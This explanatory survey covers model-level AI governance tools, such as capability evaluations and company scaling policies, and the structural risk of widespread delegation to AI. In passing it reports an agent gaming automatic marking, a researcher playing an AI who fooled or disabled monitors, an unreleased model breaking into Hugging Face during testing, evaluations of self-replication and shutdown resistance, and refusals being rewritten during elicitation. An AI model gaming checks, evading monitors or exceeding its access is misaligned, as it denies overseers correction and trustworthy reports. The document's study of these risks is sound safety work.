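# Model-level AI governance tools and structural risk from widespread delegation to AI

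## Structural risk and what a governance tool needs to act on it

AI governance covers the laws, company policies and technical practices meant to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Between 2022 and 2024, the main tools for governing advanced AI applied to individual frontier models. A model is a trained program that turns an input into an output, and a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Developers and outside testers ran capability evaluations to test whether a model could do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon. Companies published scaling policies, committing to add safeguards, or to stop, once a model reached set capabilities. Lawmakers adopted compute thresholds, which impose duties for models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

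A model can pass every test while society hands it more and more decisions. An insurer might let it settle small claims, then larger ones. A ministry might let it sort applications and, after a year, stop rereading the rejected ones. The model hasn't changed, but more depends on it, and fewer people still do the work or check it. Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people used to make, with little or no review of each one. In the opposite arrangement, called "human in the loop", a person approves each action before it happens. The harm that large-scale delegation could do is a structural risk, meaning one that arises from how AI interacts with social, economic and political forces, rather than from one system's failure or one person's misuse.

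### Accident, misuse and structure

The idea of structural risk from AI comes mainly from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, analysts usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that a person used AI unethically, most clearly with malice, for example by making a fake video to disrupt an election. An accident meant that a system behaved in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

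Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents was useful but too narrow, because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person abuses the technology or a system goes wrong. People then think of remedies that act on that step too, such as writing ethical guidelines for engineers, restricting obviously dangerous technology and punishing culprits. Often the causal chain is much longer, and someone could have intervened earlier in it.

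Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, which nobody misused and which worked as designed. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped turn defensive decisions made under uncertainty into a general war.

The distinction depends on whether the danger would have dropped sharply if one person had been kinder, more careful or more competent. If so, it makes sense to concentrate on that person. In many situations, though, the danger would have stayed about the same, because the next person in that position would have faced the same incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope can matter more than whatever set the snow moving.

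AI can change the situations in which people make decisions. If better data analysis let a state locate its rival's hidden nuclear missiles, the rival would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and this might lead to a war even if no AI system fought in it. Existing pressures also shape how people build and use AI. Investigators found that the Uber self-driving car involved in a fatal crash in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More and better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

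The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, so the headings overlap. Whittlestone and a co-author conclude in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is best understood as a perspective on any risk, and that on this reading it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is "structural". But they single out some cases that involve neither malice nor incompetence. In one, capable and well-meaning actors gradually hand control to increasingly advanced systems because they cannot otherwise stay economically or militarily competitive. That case matters most for delegation, since there is no culprit to stop or fault to repair.

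Later classifications kept the idea under various names. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind list structural risks beside misuse, misalignment (an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent) and mistakes, and warn that the four areas overlap. They define structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that better conduct by any one person, or better alignment or safeguards in any one system, would not have prevented. Dafoe is a co-author, and the definition keeps a recognisable form of the 2019 counterfactual. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international panel's survey of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its "systemic risks" arise from how AI changes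 behaviour, organisations and social structures, so they are close to structural risk as defined here, though the European Union's AI Act gives the same phrase another meaning.

### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of delegation as a structural risk. Its hypothesis is that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden takeover.

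Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why large institutions serve human interests as well as they do. Part of the answer is explicit control, since people vote and choose what to buy. The other part is that economies, states and cultures have always needed human labour and thought to function, so they could not neglect people's needs indefinitely. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep those citizens productive and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to represent them. The influence people have because institutions need them is hard to appreciate, since nobody has yet seen an advanced society without it.

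Competition pushes decision-makers to replace people with machines that do a job better or more cheaply, because those who hold out lose ground to those who switch. Each decision can be sensible on its own. A manager who replaces a slow human approval step with a fast and accurate automated one is doing the job well, and the firm gains. Yet thousands of such decisions can together reduce human influence without anyone intending it, and without any AI system seeking power or deceiving anyone.

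Kulveit and colleagues give two further reasons why the process would be hard to stop. First, where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. Second, institutions affect one another. A country might try to protect human economic power through legislation, but companies that profit from replacing people can use their growing wealth to influence legislators and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the economy, the state and culture drift away from human interests together, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently. They think methods for making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. They call for ways to estimate how far the process has gone, and propose indicators for it.

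This argument relies on ordinary political economy when it says that firms adopt cheaper ways of working and that governments attend to whoever funds them. Its claim that the loss would be irreversible is much more speculative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes three steps that would have to occur: authority passes to AI-mediated processes, people's meaningful agency erodes, and then the realistic means of restoring it disappear. Each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone does not establish an irreversible loss, because people may keep effective decision rights, have replacements available, or have institutions that can revise the arrangement.

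The hypothesis is also disputed as a whole. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress, and other critics deny that gradual disempowerment is a separate risk. The hypothesis has nevertheless reached a general audience, through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* in October 2026. A regulator could reject the catastrophic ending and still take an interest in the earlier steps, because an economy that could no longer take back decisions it had delegated would have a serious problem even without any prospect of human extinction.

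### Model-level governance

In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the term model-level governance for measures informed by a model's capability profile, meaning what the individual model can do. The term covers testing a model for dangerous capabilities. It also covers protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) from theft and training it to refuse certain requests, when these measures are taken because of the model's capabilities. It does not cover export controls on computer chips or legal protection for whistleblowers.

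Model-level governance assumes that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used to train it. If so, the developer is well placed to discover those abilities before release and act on them. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so only a few developers need to be checked.

Developers decide what to look for by starting from a threat model, a specific account of how AI could lead to a serious harm. Shah and colleagues describe the procedure for misuse. Analysts ask what kinds of people might attempt the harm, which of the model's capabilities they would use and how. They use the answers to identify the capabilities to test, set a level at which misuse becomes plausible and tie that level to a measurable score. For example, the threat of an attack on a power grid leads to a test of hacking skill. The corresponding test is less obvious for gradual disempowerment,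 which involves no attacker and no single dangerous skill.

Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their technical plan because such risks often need tailored solutions, and these often involve new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to supply. This choice of scope is common. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), most work on AI safety concerns the robustness, interpretability or alignment of a single system.

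Diffusion effects fall outside that scope. These are the aggregate effects that arise when many AI systems are widely deployed and interact, and nobody can predict them from one model. Goemans and colleagues give two examples. In a monoculture, one or a few models become so dominant that a subtle flaw in them appears everywhere. In a cascading failure, AI agents in interdependent systems such as financial markets trigger one another, and a small problem grows into a large one.

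### Four questions to ask of a tool

A governance tool can fail to reach a structural risk at several different points, and four questions help to keep them apart.

1. What unit does the tool cover? It may be a model, or a system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface. It may also be a firm, an industry or a whole economy.
2. What does someone measure? Candidates include a model's skill at a task, the computing power used in training, money lost, and the share of decisions that no person reviews.
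3. What triggers action? A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a scaling policy calls for stronger safeguards. A usage threshold depends instead on how widely or heavily people rely on an AI system. Some tools have no fixed trigger and leave the matter to an official's judgement.
4. Who is the duty-holder, the person or organisation that the rule obliges to act?

A speed camera checks one car at a time and measures its speed. If the car is over the limit, the driver has to pay a fine. In a traffic jam, every car is under the limit, so the camera issues no fines even though it is working properly. To deal with congestion, someone has to count cars, decide how many are too many, and have authority over the road.

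Of the things a governance tool needs, the duty-holder is likely to be the hardest to identify for structural risk. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, suggest that people like to think of safety as something a model has or lacks partly because this would make accountability simple, with a company liable only if its model's safety guarantees failed. A structural risk has no such obvious party to hold liable, since by definition changing one person or one system would not have prevented it. Legislators can still impose a duty on whoever is well placed to act, provided they can say what that party must do and when. Many countries, for example, require employers to withhold income tax from wages without implying that the employers have done anything wrong.

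### An invented example

In a simple hypothetical case, a developer releases a single model that passes all its release tests, and never changes it. Over three years, the share of firms that let the model approve purchases without review rises from 2% to 70%. Each firm's error rate falls over the same period, with fewer duplicate invoices paid and fewer wrong parts ordered, so every finance director who made the switch can defend it with figures.

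If the firms are of similar size, unreviewed approvals have multiplied by 35. Even if the error rate has halved, there are still about seventeen times as many mistakes that no person had a chance to catch. But human buyers make mistakes too, so the total number of mistakes across the economy may well have fallen.

The more important changes are in how the mistakes are distributed and what firms could do about them. A blind spot in the model once exposed one firm in fifty and now exposes seven in ten at once. A dishonest supplier who learns how to word an invoice so that the model approves it can use that wording almost anywhere. Meanwhile, many of the people who used to do the purchasing have moved to other work, and a firm that brought them back would bear a cost that its competitors did not.

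None of this is visible in a single transaction. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly observe that a phishing email can look like an ordinary one because the malicious part is on a web page that is never shown to the model. A request to approve a purchase also looks the same whether or not a manager will check the answer. The rise from 2% to 70% is visible only when someone combines information from many firms.

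Even with that figure, judging whether anything was wrong would require knowing how easily firms could return to human buyers. If most could do so within a month, the change might simply be an improvement. If they could not, because the staff and the knowledge had gone, the same 70% would reflect a dependence that no firm had chosen or could undo by itself.

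## Capability evaluations

The case for building AI governance around capability evaluations comes largely from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), whose 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They pointed out that safety rules for food, drugs, airliners and cars already rely on assessments of new products, and wanted model evaluation to inform every major decision about training and releasing a model.

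Shevlane and colleagues argued that developers should use dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model could cause extreme harm and alignment evaluations to test whether it would, for example by checking whether it resists shutdown or pursues goals that nobody gave it. They expected alignment to be much harder to test, because a model can output a statement that it does not object to shutdown and still act differently when it has a real chance to prevent one.

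Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, without claiming the list was complete: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (for example, telling a test from real use) and self-proliferation (a model breaking out of its environment and running AI systems elsewhere). Most of these are useful for attacking or influencing people, and a few would help an AI evade oversight. They deliberately left out generally useful skills such as understanding text, though they thought these might matter too. A firm that lets a model approve invoices relies on those general skills.

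### What counts as an extreme risk

Shevlane and colleagues call a risk extreme if the harm would be very large, even relative to the scale of deployment. They suggest some rough measures: tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order. One of their examples of disruption is "the widespread disempowerment of publics, governments, and other human-led organisations", the same outcome that Kulveit and colleagues worried about two years later.

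Shevlane and colleagues nevertheless left structural risks out of scope. They called these risks important, but reasoned that they depend especially heavily on how an AI system interacts with social, political and economic forces, and that testing a model reveals less about factors outside it. They cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe on this point, and Dafoe co-wrote both papers.

The definition is based on the size of the outcome, so it is consistent to exclude some outcomes because of how they come about. Evaluators look for the skills an AI system would need to take control of institutions against its developer's wishes, or to help a would-be dictator take control of them. If people instead handed over the same control gradually because the systems worked well, the outcome could be just as extreme, but the evaluations would not cover it. Under the phrase about the scale of deployment, a harm made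 up of millions of small losses also hardly counts as extreme, since it is large only because deployment is wide.

### From a threat to a score

An evaluation starts with a threat model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, chose one in which an AI system spreads without human help. The system would earn money, buy computing power, install copies of itself and change its approach when something failed. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called this autonomous replication and adaptation. They worried about it because evaluators would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might achieve over years, which is much harder to bound than what one copy does in a test.

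Evaluators next turn the threat into tasks they can set and mark. Kinniment and colleagues wrote twelve tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system, and one of the hardest was to obtain a real student's university login through a phishing email (the student had agreed to take part). They deliberately made the tasks easier than real replication. A system that could replicate in the wild should complete most or all of them, so a system that fails most of them probably can't replicate. However, a system might complete all twelve and still be unable to replicate.

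Evaluators then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A language model by itself only produces text, so Kinniment and colleagues connected it to a scaffolding program that carries out the commands in the text and reports the results back. They built four such agents from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. When an agent refused a task, the human overseer rewrote the refusal as a promise to make a plan and let the model continue. This happened ten times in one phishing run, or for about 6% of the agent's actions. The overseers rewrote refusals because they were measuring ability, and someone who stole or retrained the model might be able to remove its tendency to refuse.

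Each agent tried each task once, for a total of 48 runs. Nine runs succeeded, three succeeded partly and 36 failed. All nine successes came from four tasks: finding the password, making a phone call, listing the most-read BBC articles and looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. The best agent completed only those four. In its phishing run, it took more than a hundred actions. It researched the wrong person, built an unconvincing copy of the Harvard login page and then got stuck clicking the wrong button on a web-hosting site.

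Elicitation affected the results. With nearly the same scaffolding, a pre-release version of GPT-4 completed one task and the released version completed four. Kinniment and colleagues thought that the additional training meant to make GPT-4 helpful and harmless might have accidentally improved the skills these tasks require. They therefore warned that someone else might build a better agent from the same model, so their scores set no upper limit on its risk.

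### From a score to a decision

A score has to be compared with a danger level. Kinniment and colleagues set no pass mark. They judged that the agents were far from being able to replicate because the agents had failed at much easier tasks, but they declined to give the same assurance about the next generation of models. Shevlane and colleagues offered a more general rule, under which a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned.

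Evaluation results should affect what the developer does. In Shevlane and colleagues' plan, developers test smaller models before a large training run, repeat the tests during the run, and delay or pause it if the results are bad enough. They then decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. If they release it, they widen access gradually as evidence of safety builds up, and keep monitoring the model.

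Anthropic made a comparison of this kind for Claude Mythos 5, which it described in June 2026. It treated the model as having reached its lower danger level for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known weapons, but not the higher level, which covers novel ones. It said the second judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic then released the model in two forms. The general version, Fable 5, had extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners received Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic's scaling policy links danger levels like these to safeguards.

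With capability evaluations, it is easy to identify who is responsible, because the developer has the model, runs or permits the tests, and can withhold the product. This is a strength for any threat that a developer can reduce by changing or withholding one model.

### How the tests stand in 2026

The 2023 replication results are out of date, although OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) still recorded no successes in 100 attempts at replication tasks. A few attempts passed the automatic marking but failed when people checked them. In one, the agent had set up a web server in the required form without connecting it to a model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later built a larger set of tests, *RepliBench*, to detect replication abilities as they emerge. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of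 the time on eleven of these tests, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models still did worst at copying themselves onto new computers and keeping access to them. All the tests were simplified, so a high score did not prove that a model could replicate outside the laboratory.

Progress has also made models harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human expert if METR expects an AI agent to succeed at it half the time. To estimate it, METR tries out scaffolding on a small set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set, for about a thousand runs in all. Reviewers also check whether the agent cheated to get its scores. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried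 a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* had already described the expanded task set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost everything in it.

A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, argued in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) that saturated benchmarks make it harder to base a safety argument on an upper limit to a model's capabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours because too few tasks remained that the model could not do. Harder tasks would help, but having two experts attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

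When capability tests stopped being informative, Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and they answered that it could not. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and concluded that another such survey, about the use of the model, gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the company noted that the test appeared saturated and relied on simulation.

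So capability evaluation has difficulty even with the threats it was designed for. Better tests could ease much of this difficulty, but they would do little to address structural risk.

### Ten firms or ten million

METR's agents completed nine of 48 runs in 2023. That result depended on the model, the scaffolding, the tasks and the marking, but not on how many people relied on the model. It would have been the same whether ten firms were using GPT-4 or ten million were using it to approve every purchase they made.

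Wide use of a model can change its score indirectly. Users discover better ways of prompting it, which evaluators can copy, and developers may train the next version on what they learn from customers. In both cases the score changes because the model or the elicitation has improved, but a firm that stops checking the model's answers does not affect it.

Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to widen access to a model only as they gather evidence that it is safe, which limits how many people can reach a dangerous capability. But good test results also encourage delegation, because they remove a reason for limiting access and make the model more attractive to a manager who is considering dropping a review step. A model that deserves its good results may therefore spread further and faster than one that does not.

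Capability tests can give some early warning of delegation, because firms can't usefully delegate work that models are unable to do. A rapid rise in METR's time horizon is a reason to expect more delegation, as is AISI's finding in May 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete had been doubling every few months. But METR warns against reading its figures as a forecast of automation. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear success criteria, and need little background knowledge, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that a program cannot mark. Organizations can also delegate work before models can do it well. A ministry can stop rereading rejected applications whether or not the model sorts them well, and plenty of clerical work needs nothing close to a frontier model.

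### Widening the evaluation

Evaluations can cover more than the model itself. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) proposed evaluation at three layers. At the capability layer, a tester might measure how often a system produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, researchers would study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is using the system and for what purpose. At the systemic impact layer, they would look for effects on public knowledge or on trust in the news media.

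Weidinger and colleagues borrowed their reasoning from safety engineering. Engineers once assessed a plant by checking each component for faults and adding up the results. That method fails for complex systems in which people and software interact freely, because the interactions can cause accidents. Weidinger and colleagues noted that some AI harms may be too small to detect in any single conversation and become noticeable only across a society. Their example is knowledge and creative work becoming more uniform because everyone relies on the same few systems. The shared blind spot in the invented purchasing case is the same kind of harm.

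The proposal was well ahead of practice. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published between 2018 and 2023 and found that most examined a model's outputs in isolation. Few studied people using AI or its wider effects. Evaluators also tended to reuse existing tests. For example, two sets of questions written to test whether a program could work out whom a pronoun refers to became common measures of social bias, and researchers then applied the same narrow idea to image generators. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) points out that tests covering a whole conversation tended to assume a malicious user. Neither kind of test would detect an ordinary clerk checking the machine's work a little less carefully each month.

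More recent evaluations have included human participants. AISI found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. This is a better test of danger than quizzing the model, though the threat is still misuse by an individual. AISI has also studied ordinary reliance on chatbots, and estimated that 13% of eligible British voters used them to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a related experiment, people who asked a chatbot about political issues gained accurate beliefs and lost false ones to almost exactly the same extent as people who searched the internet.

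The political result is reassuring about individuals, but this kind of experiment cannot show how widespread chatbot use affects a country. A person's political knowledge could depend partly on their own chatbot use and partly on how many other people use chatbots, because newspapers that lose their readers close. The experiment's chatbot users and searchers have the same newspapers available, so closures would reduce knowledge equally in both groups, and comparing their averages would not reveal the loss. To detect it, researchers would have to compare places or periods with different amounts of AI use.

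AISI came closest to measuring delegation in its study of finance. It classified more than 1,000 publicly listed interfaces that let AI systems use financial tools by how much autonomy each allows. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces increasingly let AI systems carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, instead of only reading and analysing data. This finding does not rely on model test scores. AISI did not establish how many firms had connected an interface, how much money moved through it or whether a person approved each transfer. It also says that its work on societal impacts focuses on those closely tied to progress in capabilities, as opposed to "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". A slow transfer of decisions to AI across an economy is probably one of these diffuse effects.

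Evaluators have also begun to examine organisations. In an exercise described in METR's *June 2026 progress report*, a researcher playing the role of an AI model disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, although also monitoring the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR has since published an independent assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. These evaluations provide information about a firm and its working practices, which is the kind of information an assessment of delegation needs. However, the firms involved are AI developers, which expect scrutiny of their models. An insurer that has delegated its small claims to an AI system has no similar custom of inviting evaluators in, and evaluators could not assess a whole economy by relying on invitations from individual firms.

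Multi-agent tests address another gap by putting several AI systems together and observing how they interact. Shevlane and colleagues already wanted to know whether a model could be induced to collude with other AI systems against human interests. A larger test might place hundreds of purchasing agents in a simulated market and give them a misleading invoice, to see whether they all accept it and whether the mistake spreads. This could reveal a monoculture or a cascading failure that no test of a single agent would show. But the experimenter has to choose how many agents there are, what they control and how often a person checks them. The simulation can estimate what would happen if 70% of firms had stopped reviewing purchases, but finding the true percentage requires data from real firms.

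Weidinger and colleagues gave developers the main responsibility for testing capabilities, and the makers of applications the main responsibility for studying users. They thought governments and other outside bodies were often best placed to assess systemic impact, which takes a long time and needs public data. This division leaves open who must act on a bad result when no single developer or customer caused it.

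Weidinger and colleagues also recognised Collingridge's dilemma: early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but do not know its effects, and by the time they know the effects, change is difficult. Pilot studies and staged releases soften the dilemma. They also wanted organisations to be able to suspend a system already in use until they had resolved any concerns. AISI's research gives a small indication of what suspension might involve. When the companion service CharacterAI went down briefly one day in June, posts in an online user forum rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly rate, and many described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. If a regulator suspended a model that most firms relied on for purchasing, it would also stop the purchasing, unless the firms had kept people who could still do it.

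## Company scaling policies

Scaling policies commit developers in advance to act on the results of capability evaluations. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar policies, according to Williams and Freund's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these policies.

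Company scaling policies began as voluntary promises. Each company writes its own policy, judges when it applies and can change it later. The policy therefore shows which dangers the company is prepared to delay a product for.

### If-then commitments

Anthropic (2026) describes its original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company must introduce stricter safeguards. These commitments have force because the company has to wait if the safeguards aren't ready.

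In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set out AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. The company placed its own models at level 2 because they showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. Level 3 would apply if access to a model substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if the model succeeded at half of a list of tasks related to self-replication.

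At level 3, Anthropic would have to protect a model's weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them. It would not release the model until expert testers had tried hard to misuse it and found no risk of catastrophe. If it became able to build stronger models before it could take these precautions, it would pause training or delay release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected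 systems without human help. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be adequate at that level, so it promised to halt further development until it had.

That promise became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused work on Astra, stopped one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that added roughly 20% to the computing cost. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and described the stronger safeguards it would need.

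An if-then commitment depends on somebody noticing that its condition has been met, and the same month showed that this can fail. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring this model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In Astra's case, OpenAI did notice, and it gave up time and computing power as a result. This is good evidence that these policies can affect a company's behaviour when the company has named the danger and knows how to test for it.

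The rules about when to retest a model matter for delegation. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a model. OpenAI also retests an existing model after a significant change in how it offers the model, such as releasing the weights or letting customers retrain it.

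In the hypothetical purchasing case, the developer keeps selling the same model on the same terms, so neither rule would have required a new test even though use of the model grew.

Precise rules make a company easier to check. In a review of its scaling policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left some basic elicitation techniques out of others. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders can dispute that judgement only because the policy set a specific interval for evaluations.

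### Direct damage

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defined as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as a rough scale. The policy's first footnote excluded "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", although Anthropic called them important.

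This exclusion covers almost everything that makes delegation a structural risk. Suppose a dishonest supplier discovers how to word an invoice so that the model approves it, and ten million firms lose $20,000 each. The total of $200 billion is large enough, but the model's part in the damage is indirect, because the supplier committed the fraud and the finance directors chose to stop reviewing purchases. Yet the losses could not have grown so large without the model.

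Anthropic had practical reasons for the limit. A scaling policy mainly commits a company to improve its safeguards or hold back its own product, and that commitment is credible only if those steps would prevent the harm. Anthropic identified two sources of catastrophe that fit this description: people who misuse a model, and a model that acts and spreads by itself against its designers' intentions. It said it studied societal impacts in other work, which did not include a promise to delay anything.

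### From one company's risk to the industry's

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep the risk acceptable, but the company rewrote the policy nine months later.

Anthropic said that parts of the original plan had worked. The policy had pushed it to develop classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block material about weapons. The company had activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost, and other developers had adopted similar policies.

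The thresholds proved far more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

Some of the safeguards for later levels also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the think tank RAND judged that meeting its highest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

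Version 3.0 (February 2026) therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the split, in version 3.4 as in 3.0, by arguing that the total risk depends on all developers. If one careful company paused development to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

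In 2023 Anthropic had taken nearly the opposite position. It wrote that the danger of other companies' language models did not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous, citing the fear of a race to the bottom.

The newer argument closely resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of structural risk. The next company in Anthropic's position would face the same incentives, so restraint by one company may change little. Anthropic concluded that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. But its argument addresses competition among frontier developers and leaves out the insurers, ministries and purchasing departments whose decisions determine how much work goes to AI.

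Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because it would have faced public scrutiny for breaking a promise to pause but would not face it for admitting to high risk in a report and justifying release anyway. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

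Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably after studying it more closely. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and the old policy contained an escape clause that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about these limits than to keep a commitment it would not follow. They valued the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, although the company still largely judges its own progress.

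They added that if collective action was really the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, which it has since done. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development. Amodei still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable.

Two duties to delay remain in version 3.4, and both depend on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither duty applies in the more likely case, where some competitors are careful and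 others aren't, or nobody can tell.

Anthropic can still pause when no rule requires it to. In late November 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

### The usage threshold

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on 2 December 2026. The policy lists its thresholds in a table whose first column is headed "Capability or usage threshold". Two of the four rows concern chemical and biological weapons, and another concerns automated research. The remaining row covers AI systems that are "highly relied on" and is the closest thing to a usage threshold in the policies of the three companies compared here.

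Heavy reliance is only one of the conditions in that row. Anthropic's definition also requires that the systems have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals independently and to deceive. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that would substantially and irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

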